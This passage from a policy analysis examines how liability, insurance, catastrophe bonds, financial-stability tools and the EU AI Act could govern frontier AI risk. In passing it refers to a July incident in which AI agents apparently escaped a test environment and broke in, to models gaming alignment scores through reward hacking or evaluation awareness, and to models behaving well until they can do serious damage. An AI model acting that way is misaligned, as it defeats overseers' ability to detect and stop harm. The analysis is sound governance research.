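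They recommend testing followed by approval. If the regulator's own estimate of harm is low, the developer may release at once. Otherwise the regulator limits the number of test users, and after the test it either approves full release or orders withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants a larger test than is best for society and so uses the full number allowed. Within the model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome, and it still works under limited liability.

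A minister should hear the model's assumptions along with its result. No developer in the model is more worried than the regulator, and welfare is judged by the regulator's beliefs, so the regulator can't turn out to be too cautious. The first-period release must also be reversible. Otherwise a test has no value and the regulator can only allow or forbid the release, which is roughly the situation with an AI model that anyone can download. The 2026 version also takes the algorithm as given. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), developers chose how far to go beyond existing technology, and the same policy fell short because they could choose badly. Finally, harm in the model comes only from users, so a limit on their number would not have affected the July test, which had no users outside OpenAI.

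### Liability for near misses

American tort law can already make firms pay for harm after it happens, because it lets injured people sue for compensation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that it can support regulation but not replace it. A victim has to show that the developer's conduct caused her loss, and she can collect only what the firm has. Cases take years, and most settle before a judgment that would guide other firms. The usual standard is negligence, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. That standard may discourage a developer from looking for dangers, since its own records could help a plaintiff.

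They also worry about something like a winner's curse. If only the fear of lawsuits restrains developers, those that judge their models safest will be the most eager to release them, even if that judgement is irrational. The same optimism makes the tax on realised harm ineffective.

Weil (2024) replied three months later in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He agrees that existing law deters very large harms poorly but thinks courts or legislatures can fix it. He argues that a tax suits carbon emissions because officials can easily measure them but can hardly trace any particular damage to one emitter. With AI, he expects a developer's contribution to risk to be hard to measure in advance and the harm to be easier to trace afterwards.

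No firm could pay for the largest catastrophes, so Weil would add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been far worse. In his example, an AI system uses deception and coercion to recruit patients for a risky drug trial. A hundred of them suffer 100,000 dollars of harm each, or 10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars, which is an expected harm of 2 billion. The developer would therefore pay another 2 billion dollars in punitive damages, or 20 million to each patient.

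With these figures, the developer pays the full expected harm only if a lawsuit is certain to follow. If only one such deployment in ten led to a case like this, the award would have to be 20 billion to have the same effect. For the hypothetical firm, ordinary liability misses 42 billion dollars of expected harm. If near misses follow 10 per cent of such deployments, an award of 420 billion would make up the difference, and the firm could pay it. If they follow fewer than about 5 per cent, the necessary award exceeds the firm's 800 billion, and the original problem returns. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely, and that the cheapest ways of avoiding small harms may do little to prevent large ones. A firm could then protect itself from lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely.

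Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. They usually require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards far above the actual loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the loss would be upheld, and the drug-trial award is 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts could drop the malice requirement and that legislation could do it faster. The July incident would be a natural test case, since OpenAI could afford to pay for the damage. But a court would have to estimate how likely a far worse outcome had been, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

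The two sides also disagree about strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Weil favours it because it rewards developers for finding new safety methods, whereas under negligence they need only use established ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues see those benefits but fear that strict liability would suppress useful work. Their concern is valid when much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the developer. Suppose the hypothetical release, with the safeguard, also brought 60 billion dollars of such benefits. Society would gain 40 billion, but a fully liable firm would still expect to lose 20 billion and would cancel the release. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly and keeping the charge for harm. That is sound in principle, but the government would have to estimate the benefits as well as the harm.

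### Bringing in other people's money

Friedman proposes putting more than one firm's assets at stake. If a frontier developer could not pay in full for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers would cover the rest, in shares that reflect how risky each of them is. A formula could estimate riskiness from computing power, model size and revenue. American states run similar schemes for failed insurance companies.

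Suppose the hypothetical firm's rivals have $2.2 trillion between them. The firm's own calculation doesn't change, since it still stands to lose at most $800 billion, but its release now exposes the rivals to an expected cost of $22 billion. The safeguard would save them $11 billion, so they would gain even if they paid for it themselves. Friedman expects the scheme to work this way, with developers watching one another, agreeing on safety practices and sharing tools.

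The familiar objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Friedman replies that the responsible firm can be made to use up its own assets first, and that the hazard already exists, with victims paying instead of rivals. This answers the objection reasonably well. A harder problem is whether rivals could see enough of what the firm was doing. OpenAI needed until 20 July to connect its own agents with the break-in, and a competitor would be unlikely to have done so sooner. A catastrophe might also reduce the value of every AI company at once, just when their money was needed.

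Insurance turns a small chance of ruin into a yearly premium. Weil would require developers to carry more cover as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, and a developer that could neither find an insurer nor hold enough capital itself could not deploy the model. To insure the $4.2 trillion of harm beyond its assets, the hypothetical firm would owe a premium of at least $42 billion, so it would drop the release. The safeguard would save the firm $21 billion of that premium, but only if the insurer inspected the firm and based the premium on what it found rather than charging a flat rate.

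People have long disputed whether insurers do this well enough to outweigh moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks they could for frontier AI, but only with government help. He recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, with cover provided by one specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that anyone can insure a risk so uncertain and large, and note that insurers normally insist on a cap. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies, which supports that doubt for now.

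Catastrophe bonds would raise the money from investors. An insurer worried about hurricanes sells a bond, puts the proceeds in a safe account and pays investors high interest. If a hurricane of a stated strength strikes, the insurer keeps the money; otherwise the investors get it back. A law could make AI developers issue such bonds before a release and pledge the proceeds to victims. Compensation would then depend less on the developer staying solvent, and the public could use the interest rate to estimate the risk.

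A catastrophe bond for hurricanes can use wind speed to trigger payment, but nobody has an equivalent measure for an AI catastrophe. The detailed payment conditions of the World Bank's 2017 pandemic bonds delayed the money for Covid-19 until more than a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The market for catastrophe bonds is also worth only tens of billions of dollars, while the hypothetical AI catastrophe would cost trillions.

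### Jones's estimate of justified spending

All these instruments try to make developers spend the right amount on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what that amount would be for society as a whole. He starts from the value US agencies place on a life when they assess safety rules, roughly 10 million dollars. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than annual economic output per person, about 85,000 dollars.

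What people should actually spend depends on whether spending works. In Jones's model, a representative person can consume her income or use part of it to reduce a single risk of extinction. If *s* is the share of income she spends on safety, the best choice satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

where δ is the risk, *V* is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With cautious values of 1 per cent for δ, 180 for *V* and 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, and so, very nearly, is the share.

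Jones's fuller calculation assumes a 1 per cent risk that arrives in ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in a third of them.

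Those zeros arise because spending isn't worthwhile when the product of three numbers is below 1: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, as a fraction of annual GDP. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would be 0.3, and optimal spending in the model would be zero.

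So the 65 per cent figure is the share of the assumed combinations in which heavy spending would be justified, not the probability that it is justified. Jones chose the ranges himself, and the one for effectiveness runs from useless to almost perfect because he had no better evidence. The estimate is most useful as an answer to people who think that only concern for distant generations could justify large sums, since the main case gives those generations no weight. It doesn't establish who should pay, or that safety researchers could make good use of 1 per cent of GDP, about 850 dollars a year for every American. The person in the model both bears the risk and pays to reduce it, so there is no third party. Jones raises externalities only in his conclusion, where he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

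### Where the price is hard to set

Every calculation so far has used a probability that nobody knows. An official can partly avoid this problem by calculating how low the probability must be for a release to be worthwhile. The hypothetical release earns 10 billion dollars and could do 5 trillion dollars of harm, so the chance of catastrophe must be below 0.2 per cent, and she can ask the developer to show that it is. Showing this from a track record alone would take about 1,500 comparable releases without a catastrophe, by the 3/*n* rule from the drug-trial comparison.

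Weil replies that any policy, including doing nothing, rests on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after a system has failed in a way that reveals the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues would have regulators learn from limited release. Both replies are fair for dangers that appear on a small scale first, but neither would work for a model that behaves well until it has the opportunity to do serious damage.

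Damages are supposed to compensate for a loss and deter people from causing it, but some harms would leave nobody to compensate, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no working court to award damages. Economists answer that deterrence has to happen beforehand, through approval, insurance or a charge on expected harm. Valuing the loss is harder. The 10 million dollar figure comes from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. It doesn't imply that anyone would sell their life for that sum, or that the end of humanity would cost 10 million dollars multiplied by the population. The valuation also depends on whether future people count. When Jones gives some weight to one future generation the size of the present one, the best level of spending in his main case rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

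Without regulation, the fact that developers would die too gives them too little reason to avoid the risk of extinction. The model of Guerreiro and colleagues includes a term for a developer's exposure to the harm, but even a fully exposed developer counts only the harm to its own household, while society counts the harm to every household. At 10 million dollars per life, an executive should give up about 100,000 dollars to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, and his share of a 10-billion-dollar release could easily be worth more. He may also think that the danger will arrive whatever he does. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, saying that he held back on AI until he concluded that it was happening with or without him.

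In other cases, victims never learn what caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She may not find out that AI was involved, let alone whose. If victims can trace only a quarter of such harms, developers expect to pay only a quarter of the cost. The standard remedy is to multiply damages by four in successful cases, but this fails for large harms because a firm can't pay more than its assets. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that hard-to-trace harm strengthens the case for rules that apply before release. Weil concedes that liability cannot reach some indirect effects, as when one company publishes a model, a competitor catches up, and a third company responds by rushing out a dangerous product.

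Another objection is that firms may feel entitled to cause a harm once they have paid for it. There is some evidence that people react this way. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw the fine as the price of extra time. A handful of AI companies may not behave like parents, but ministers who charged them for harm would also be implying that they could buy permission, and the harms would be far worse.

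Economists can reply that their methods often support a ban. The policy proposed by Guerreiro and colleagues requires the withdrawal of any algorithm whose expected harm exceeds its benefit, and Weil's insurance rule would block a developer that nobody will insure. But such a ban lasts only while the benefit is small. If the hypothetical release earned 60 billion dollars instead of 10 billion, it would pass the test even without the safeguard, although outsiders would face the same 1 per cent chance of the same catastrophe. The alternative is what Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed called a property rule in 1972. Under a property rule, one party needs the other's consent before imposing a harm, whereas under a liability rule it can impose the harm and pay for it. No developer could ask everyone who might suffer in a catastrophe, so a legislature would have to consent on their behalf.

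## Restating AI risk as financial systemic risk

Taxes, lawsuits and insurance mostly deal with one developer and one release at a time. Before 2008, financial supervisors similarly checked whether each bank could cover its own risks. Then several large firms that had met the requirements collapsed or needed rescue within weeks of one another. Supervisors have since developed a vocabulary for failures that coincide or spread.

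### From bank runs to 2008

Officials still use the definition of systemic risk that the International Monetary Fund and two other international bodies gave the G20 governments in 2009. They defined it as the risk of a disruption to financial services that results from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the rest of the economy. By this definition, a bank's failure isn't systemic if other banks can easily take over its customers. EU AI law uses the same phrase for large-scale harm from powerful models, and Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh have criticised this usage.

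The oldest example is the bank run. Suppose a bank takes $1 from each of 100 depositors, keeps $10 in cash and lends $90 to businesses for several years. The loans are good, but selling them today would raise only 70 cents on the dollar, or $63. If everyone asked for their money now, the bank would have $73 to pay out, and the last 27 people in the queue would get nothing. A depositor who expects others to withdraw therefore has good reason to withdraw before them, even if she thinks the loans are sound.

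*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors financial stability, sorts the sources of systemic risk into five channels. A bank run is a case of liquidity mismatch, where a firm has promised to pay on demand but holds assets that it can't sell quickly at full price.

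Common exposure means many firms hold the same risk. Before 2008, banks in America and Europe had bought securities backed by American mortgages, so falling house prices hurt them all at once. Interconnectedness means one firm's failure causes losses at others. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, a large money-market fund that held its debt could no longer repay investors in full, and investors then pulled out of similar funds. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses at many banks. Cecchetti and colleagues note that even the firms dealing with AIG couldn't see most of its exposures.

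Lack of substitutes means that a critical service has very few suppliers, so nobody can step in when one of them fails. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows machines, and staff had to repair each one by hand. The Financial Stability Board speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* also describes a later Google Cloud failure in London that interrupted card payments and cash withdrawals at the online bank Revolut, as well as services at several other firms.

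The remaining channel is leverage, the use of borrowed money. A bank with $100 of assets and $5 of its own funds has leverage of 20. If its assets lose 2 per cent of their value, it has $98 of assets and $3 of its own funds, and its leverage is almost 33. To get back to 20, it must sell $38 of assets, leaving $60. When many banks do this at once, their sales push prices down further and force another round of selling.

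### The supervisors' tools

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, identifies the banks whose failure would do the most damage by scoring large banks in five equally weighted categories: size, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes, complexity and cross-border activity. A bank's score in each category is roughly its share of the total for the world's large banks, in hundredths of a per cent, so a bank with 2 per cent of the total in every category scores 200 overall. Any bank that scores 130 or more counts as systemically important. A bank scoring 200 must hold extra capital equal to 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, or $10 billion if those assets come to $1 trillion. Higher scores bring larger surcharges.

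Capital in this sense is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. Losses use it up before they reach depositors, so a bank with more capital can survive a larger loss. Supervisors require banks to hold some capital as a buffer above the minimum, and they can raise one kind of buffer in a boom and release it in a slump.

In a stress test, the supervisor invents a severe recession and works out what each bank would lose in it. American authorities tested 19 large firms in 2009 and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall. The main American ones take effect when the S&P 500 falls by 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day. A resolution plan, or living will, explains how the authorities could close a big bank while customers can still make payments and withdraw deposits. Central banks can stop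 a run by acting as lender of last resort. If depositors know that a sound bank can borrow all the cash it needs, they have no reason to rush to withdraw their money.

### The arithmetic of monoculture

The channel that carries over most directly to AI is common exposure, in the form of monoculture, where many organisations rely on the same or similar models so that their errors coincide. Take a hundred firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* firms fail is

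C(100, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* firms from a hundred. Adding this up for all values of *k* from 10 to 100 gives a chance of about one in 13 million that ten or more fail in the same year. If the firms all depend on one model that has a 1 per cent chance of failing, all hundred fail together in 1 per cent of years. The expected number of failures is one a year either way.

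| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all hundred fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 | 1 in 13 million | practically zero |
| One shared model causes a tenth of each firm's risk | about 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fifty firms on each of two independent models | 1 | 2% | 0.01% |
| All firms on one model | 1 | 1% | 1% |

Even when the shared model accounts for only a tenth of each firm's risk, a failure of ten or more firms is about 13,000 times as likely as if the firms were independent. Splitting the firms between two models makes a large failure more likely, because either model can fail, but makes a total failure a hundred times less likely. The split is worthwhile if the damage grows faster than the number of firms affected. It usually does, because customers can switch to another firm when one of the hundred fails, but not when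 they all do.

A supervisor who judged by experience would probably make the wrong choice and prefer the shared model. Over ten years, the independent firms would have about ten failures between them, while the firms on the shared model would have a 90 per cent chance of having none.

The table also assumes that a model's chance of failing doesn't depend on how many firms use it. A popular model may be better tested, which would reduce the risk, but it is also a more attractive target for criminals. If a criminal must spend $5 million to find a usable flaw in a model and can steal $100,000 from each firm that relies on it, the attack becomes profitable once more than 50 firms share the model.

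### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying from several suppliers helps only if their models fail on different occasions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, 2025) compares the results of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. In a four-option test, two models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

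Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models grading other models' work also favoured those that resembled themselves, which matters to any bank planning to have one AI system check another. If two systems are each wrong in 5 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25 per cent. If the checker is wrong in half the cases where the first system is wrong, both are wrong in 2.5 per cent, ten times as often.

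This evidence is solid for exam questions but weaker for a crisis. Some questions have tempting wrong answers, and some answer keys are mistaken, which would make good models appear to err together. Both studies also used models that developers have since replaced. Shared errors are also a different problem from shared outages. A bank that buys from three developers should be fairly safe from an outage at one of them, unless all three use the same cloud provider, but it may get little protection from an error that all three models make.

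In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic experiments on herding in trading, with language models in place of people. The models followed the crowd less than human participants had and relied more on their private information, though instructions to maximise profit could make them herd. So AI advice might make some bubbles less likely, but it wouldn't remove the common exposure, because traders who ignore one another can still make the same mistake if they all use the same model to interpret the news.

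No firm has much reason to correct this on its own. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each firm alone. In economic terms, each firm that chooses the most popular model imposes a small negative externality on the rest.

### AI as a risk to the financial system

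"AI poses a systemic risk" can mean two things. Either could be true without the other, and they need different evidence. The first is that banks' use of AI, or criminals' use of AI against banks, could bring down the financial system. Central banks already have many of the powers they would need to act on this risk. The second is that AI development resembles finance closely enough for governments to regulate developers as they regulate banks.

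In the ESRB committee's study of the danger to finance, Cecchetti and colleagues examine which of the five channels each of eleven features of today's AI could worsen. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems affects all five. The small number of providers and the uniformity of models affect four each, while unsettled law and the inscrutability of models affect one each. They point out that a feature affecting two channels could still do more damage than one affecting four. They also consider loss of control, a feature that AI might acquire in future, and expect it to affect every channel except leverage.

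They then relate the features to the market failures that usually justify regulation.

| Market failure | AI features that cause or worsen it |
|---|---|
| Imperfect competition: a few suppliers have power over their customers | Few providers and high costs of entry; speed; unsettled law, which favours large firms |
| Information asymmetry: one side knows much more than the other | Difficulty of monitoring; overreliance; concealment; malicious use; false output; unsettled law; inscrutability; speed |
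| Bounded rationality: people with limited time and knowledge settle for "good enough" decisions | False output and dependence on past data, which make overreliance more likely |

An annex describes the external costs, which are unethical behaviour by AI systems, lost jobs and damaged communities, tension between countries with unequal access, misuse of data, and the use of energy and water. Cecchetti and colleagues say that virtually none of these is new and that AI may increase their speed and scope. They don't estimate any of the costs in money, so a treasury can't use the annex to decide how large a charge should be. Most of the costs are also only indirectly connected to financial stability, so an official who cites the annex as evidence of systemic risk would be confusing the economist's concept of external costs with the central banker's concept of systemic risk.

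They conclude overall that existing tools are probably sufficient if supervisors adjust them. Banks might need more capital against cyber-attacks and more cash against faster runs, and exchanges might need more circuit breakers. They also suggest labels on financial products that use AI, and rules that would make AI providers bear part of the losses. But they concede that concentration, uniformity and cyber-attacks may require changes "beyond the current prudential framework". They rank concentration and uniformity second and third in importance, so their overall conclusion doesn't cover two of their main worries.

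The reason is partly legal. EU financial authorities supervise banks but not AI providers, most of which are based outside the EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act applies to some technology suppliers, but Cecchetti and colleagues say it covers only their cloud services and ignores the systemic risks they create. A supervisor can therefore ask a bank what would happen if its AI provider failed, but has no power to examine the provider's model.

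It is uncertain how much finance already depends on AI. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), published in April, said the evidence suggested that financial firms had yet to adopt more advanced forms of AI. Six months later, PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) cited a survey in which 95 per cent of large financial firms had widely deployed newer AI tools in their data and technology work. Both statements can be true, since "newer tools" may include fairly routine software. Neither shows how many firms rely on the same model for the same critical task, which is the number needed for the monoculture calculation.

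### The Financial Stability Board's letters

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions. On 31 August 2026 he warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier models, calling their effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern. The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability* reports that he was concerned because AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks.

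Most of Bailey's argument uses the channels described above. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) quotes him on the system's dependence on "highly concentrated third-party service providers" and on the need to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms. He also wants firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning onto machines with nothing installed. Martin adds that companies such as Microsoft have been issuing more security fixes, but that nobody had yet observed widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws.

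A cyber-attack becomes a financial crisis when it causes a run. The UK's National Risk Register, which Martin also cites, describes an attack that overwrites the records of financial infrastructure. Repairs could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money. A 2022 Federal Reserve note says that uncertainty about an incident can also cause runs on firms that the incident did not directly affect. The note compares this to the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021, when American drivers rushed to fill their tanks and made the fuel shortage much worse.

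In the same letter, Bailey warned that investors were borrowing more to buy shares at a time of high valuations and optimism about AI, according to the FSB (2026). This concern is about share prices and would apply even if every model behaved perfectly. A briefing should keep it separate from misalignment, because limits on borrowing, rather than better safety testing, would address it.

Bailey's next letter, of 12 October, was mainly a cover note for several reports. According to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026), the letter listed AI as a risk alongside volatile government bond markets and private credit, and safe AI adoption will stay on the FSB's agenda next year. One of the reports, published on 15 October, contains twelve practices for financial firms that use AI, four of them on company-wide governance. PYMNTS notes that the FSB also withdrew earlier advice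 to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". The FSB now says that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

Almost all of this is about protecting finance. The exception is Bailey's request in August that countries support the safe release of models "on a global basis", which concerns AI developers. The FSB can't enforce that request and says only that it is looking at what it can do within its mandate.

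### Proposals to regulate AI development like finance

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes applying the post-2008 financial reforms to AI companies. It concerns models that developers use internally, like the research model behind most of the July agents. The proposal is based on two problems in banking before 2008. People discovered risks but didn't act on them, and checks on individual firms missed dangers building up across the industry.

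The system would have two layers. In the first, developers would report dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each report to specialists who could prepare defences. Under this proposal, people outside OpenAI might have learned of the June alarm before the July break-in.

The second layer would tighten controls automatically as a developer's capabilities grew, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. It relies on three measures: "effective compute-at-risk", the total hours testers have spent attacking the model, and an "alignment robustness score". The proposal also offers AI equivalents for six mechanisms in Basel III, the main post-crisis banking rules. Other proposals instead copy a financial institution, such as FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves.

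Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the mathematics of bank risk to AI agents. Both work in the Federal Reserve system, but they present the monograph as preliminary and as their own view. They start from banks' formula for the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan the bank would lose and by the amount outstanding. For an agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", or how much it can affect. Suppose an agent with access to 100,000 customer accounts has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of making an error that costs $500 per account. The expected harm is $50,000 a year. If the firm limits the agent to 1,000 accounts, the expected harm falls to $500, even though the agent is no more reliable.

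Nagaraj and Lee then consider a fleet of agents that share one underlying model, and measure the risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst outcomes. In the earlier example with a hundred independent firms, an average of 4.4 per cent of firms fail in the worst 1 per cent of years. With 10,000 independent firms, the proportion drops to about 1.3 per cent. If the firms share a single model, it is 100 per cent, however many firms there are. They prove a general version of this result, and add that agents can also spread faults to one another, which increases the risk further.

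Nagaraj and Lee conclude that governments should limit shared dependence on any one model in advance, because monitoring can't remove this kind of risk. Their strongest claim is about irreversible catastrophes. In their model, no amount of monitoring while the agents run changes the probability of one. But this follows from their assumption that review can't intercept the irreversible action. Banks do intercept some such actions, for instance by holding a large payment until a second person approves it. Nagaraj and Lee could reply that an approval step is prevention rather than monitoring, in which case the disagreement is largely about words. Either way, it matters in practice which harmful actions somebody has a chance to stop. There is often a chance to stop a transfer of money, but not a stolen model that someone is running on their own computers.

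The monograph also states that its numbers are illustrative and that nobody has yet fitted its model to real data. It therefore gives good reason to worry about shared models but doesn't estimate how much sharing is too much.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

Banking rules depend on the balance sheet, which records the money value of what a bank owns and owes. A supervisor can therefore add up the bank's exposure to mortgages or to another bank. Nobody can add up a model's exposures this way. One hospital may use the model to write letters and another to choose drug doses, and a supervisor can't tell these uses apart from the number of users or the computing power behind the model. Hours of hostile testing measure effort, and a developer could accumulate them without finding much. Reward hacking or evaluation awareness could raise an alignment score without making the model safer.

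Capital fails for another reason. It absorbs a bank's losses because both are money. An AI developer's funds could compensate some victims afterwards, as insurance does, but couldn't take back a stolen password or cure a disease. Nagaraj and Lee accept that agentic AI has no analogue of capital, and their version of a bank's risk process replaces it with limits on what an agent can do. They are probably right, but the comparison then loses the instrument on which most of the Basel system depends.

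AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. A central bank can stop a run because it can create as much money as depositors ask for. No public body can replace a failed frontier model in the same way. A government could pay for a reserve model or require critical users to keep a second supplier. Either measure would help in an outage, but would do little about an error that the backup shared.

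The most serious difference is that one AI model could do enormous harm without causing other firms to fail, for instance by helping a group make a biological weapon. Bank supervisors can usually tolerate the failure of a single bank with few links to others, and they save their strictest rules for failures that would spread. An AI regulator that looked only for links and shared weaknesses might give such a model little attention, especially if it came from a small company with few customers. The banking approach can therefore supplement direct control of dangerous capabilities but can't replace it.

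### Tools that work without a balance sheet

Supporters of the approach can reply that financial authorities themselves no longer rely only on balance sheets. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* treats reliance on common technologies as a weakness of the whole system, because one disruption can affect many firms at once. Measuring that weakness requires mapping which firms depend on which technologies.

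Stress tests are the clearest example. The Bank of England has run a cyber stress test in which firms supplied data and attended workshops on how they would respond to an attack. Together they analysed the effects on operations, finances and public confidence. An AI version might use a scenario in which a widely used model starts to give subtly wrong answers and its developer withdraws it two days later. Banks, hospitals and ministries would then have to show which services would stop and how quickly they could switch to an alternative.

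Unlike the calculations that economists need, this kind of test assumes the failure, so nobody has to know how likely it is, and a model that behaves well under observation can't distort the result. But the test depends on somebody imagining a bad enough scenario, and it shows how well society would cope with a failure, not whether the model is safe.

Incident sharing doesn't require a balance sheet either. FSB's *Cyber Resilience* describes FIRE, a common format in which financial firms can report incidents to the authorities. AI developers could use a similar format to report escapes from test environments. Their lawyers may object because the reports could help plaintiffs, so a legislature might have to limit how courts can use the reports.

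Pre-agreed triggers are the AI equivalent of circuit breakers. A developer might commit to stopping a test whenever an agent reaches the public internet without permission, so staff would not have to decide under pressure whether the event was serious. But a trigger works only if monitoring detects the event in time, and in July OpenAI noticed the escape too late for such a rule to help.

Triggers can also have side effects. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research showing that prices swing much more as a market nears the point where trading halts, which makes a halt more likely. Developers might similarly rush to finish a training run before a threshold applies, or design a model to stay just below it.

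The Basel scores could also transfer in part, because they are mostly shares of a total and don't depend on knowing how likely a bank is to fail. A regulator could rank AI providers by how many critical services use them and how long their customers would need to switch. In banking, a high score leads to a capital surcharge, which would do little for AI. A high score for an AI provider could instead lead to closer inspection, a duty to give notice before withdrawing a model, and a plan for keeping customers' services running if the provider fails. British law already lets the Treasury designate a technology supplier as critical to finance, and the financial regulators can then set rules for its resilience. Those rules protect the supplier's services to financial firms, so they wouldn't cover an unreleased model that no bank uses.

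## How EU law adopted the term systemic risk

The EU's AI Act uses the banking term "systemic risk", but with a different meaning. Under the Act, companies whose AI models carry systemic risk must test them for serious dangers and reduce the risks they find. A model can carry systemic risk in this sense even if no system is in danger of failing and no bank uses the model.

The term "systemic risk" entered the AI Act late. Under the European Commission's April 2021 proposal, a company's duties depended on what its product was for, such as sorting job applicants or controlling a medical device. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had no single purpose. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes how negotiators responded by adding a separate category for general-purpose models and using systemic risk to identify those that needed stricter rules.

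### The definition and its trigger

Two definitions in Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) depend on each other. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) then sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
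- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Reasonably foreseeable harm is enough.
- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

Recital 110 of the AI Act gives examples of systemic risks, ranging from major accidents and damage to democratic processes to models that lower the barriers to making weapons, copy themselves or set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they impose no duties themselves. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, looked for systemic risks in 86 academic documents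 and sorted them into 13 categories, including loss of control, discrimination and harm to animals. They did not judge how plausible the risks were. They note that the Act uses the term differently from finance, but they adopt its usage because they expect the law to set a precedent.

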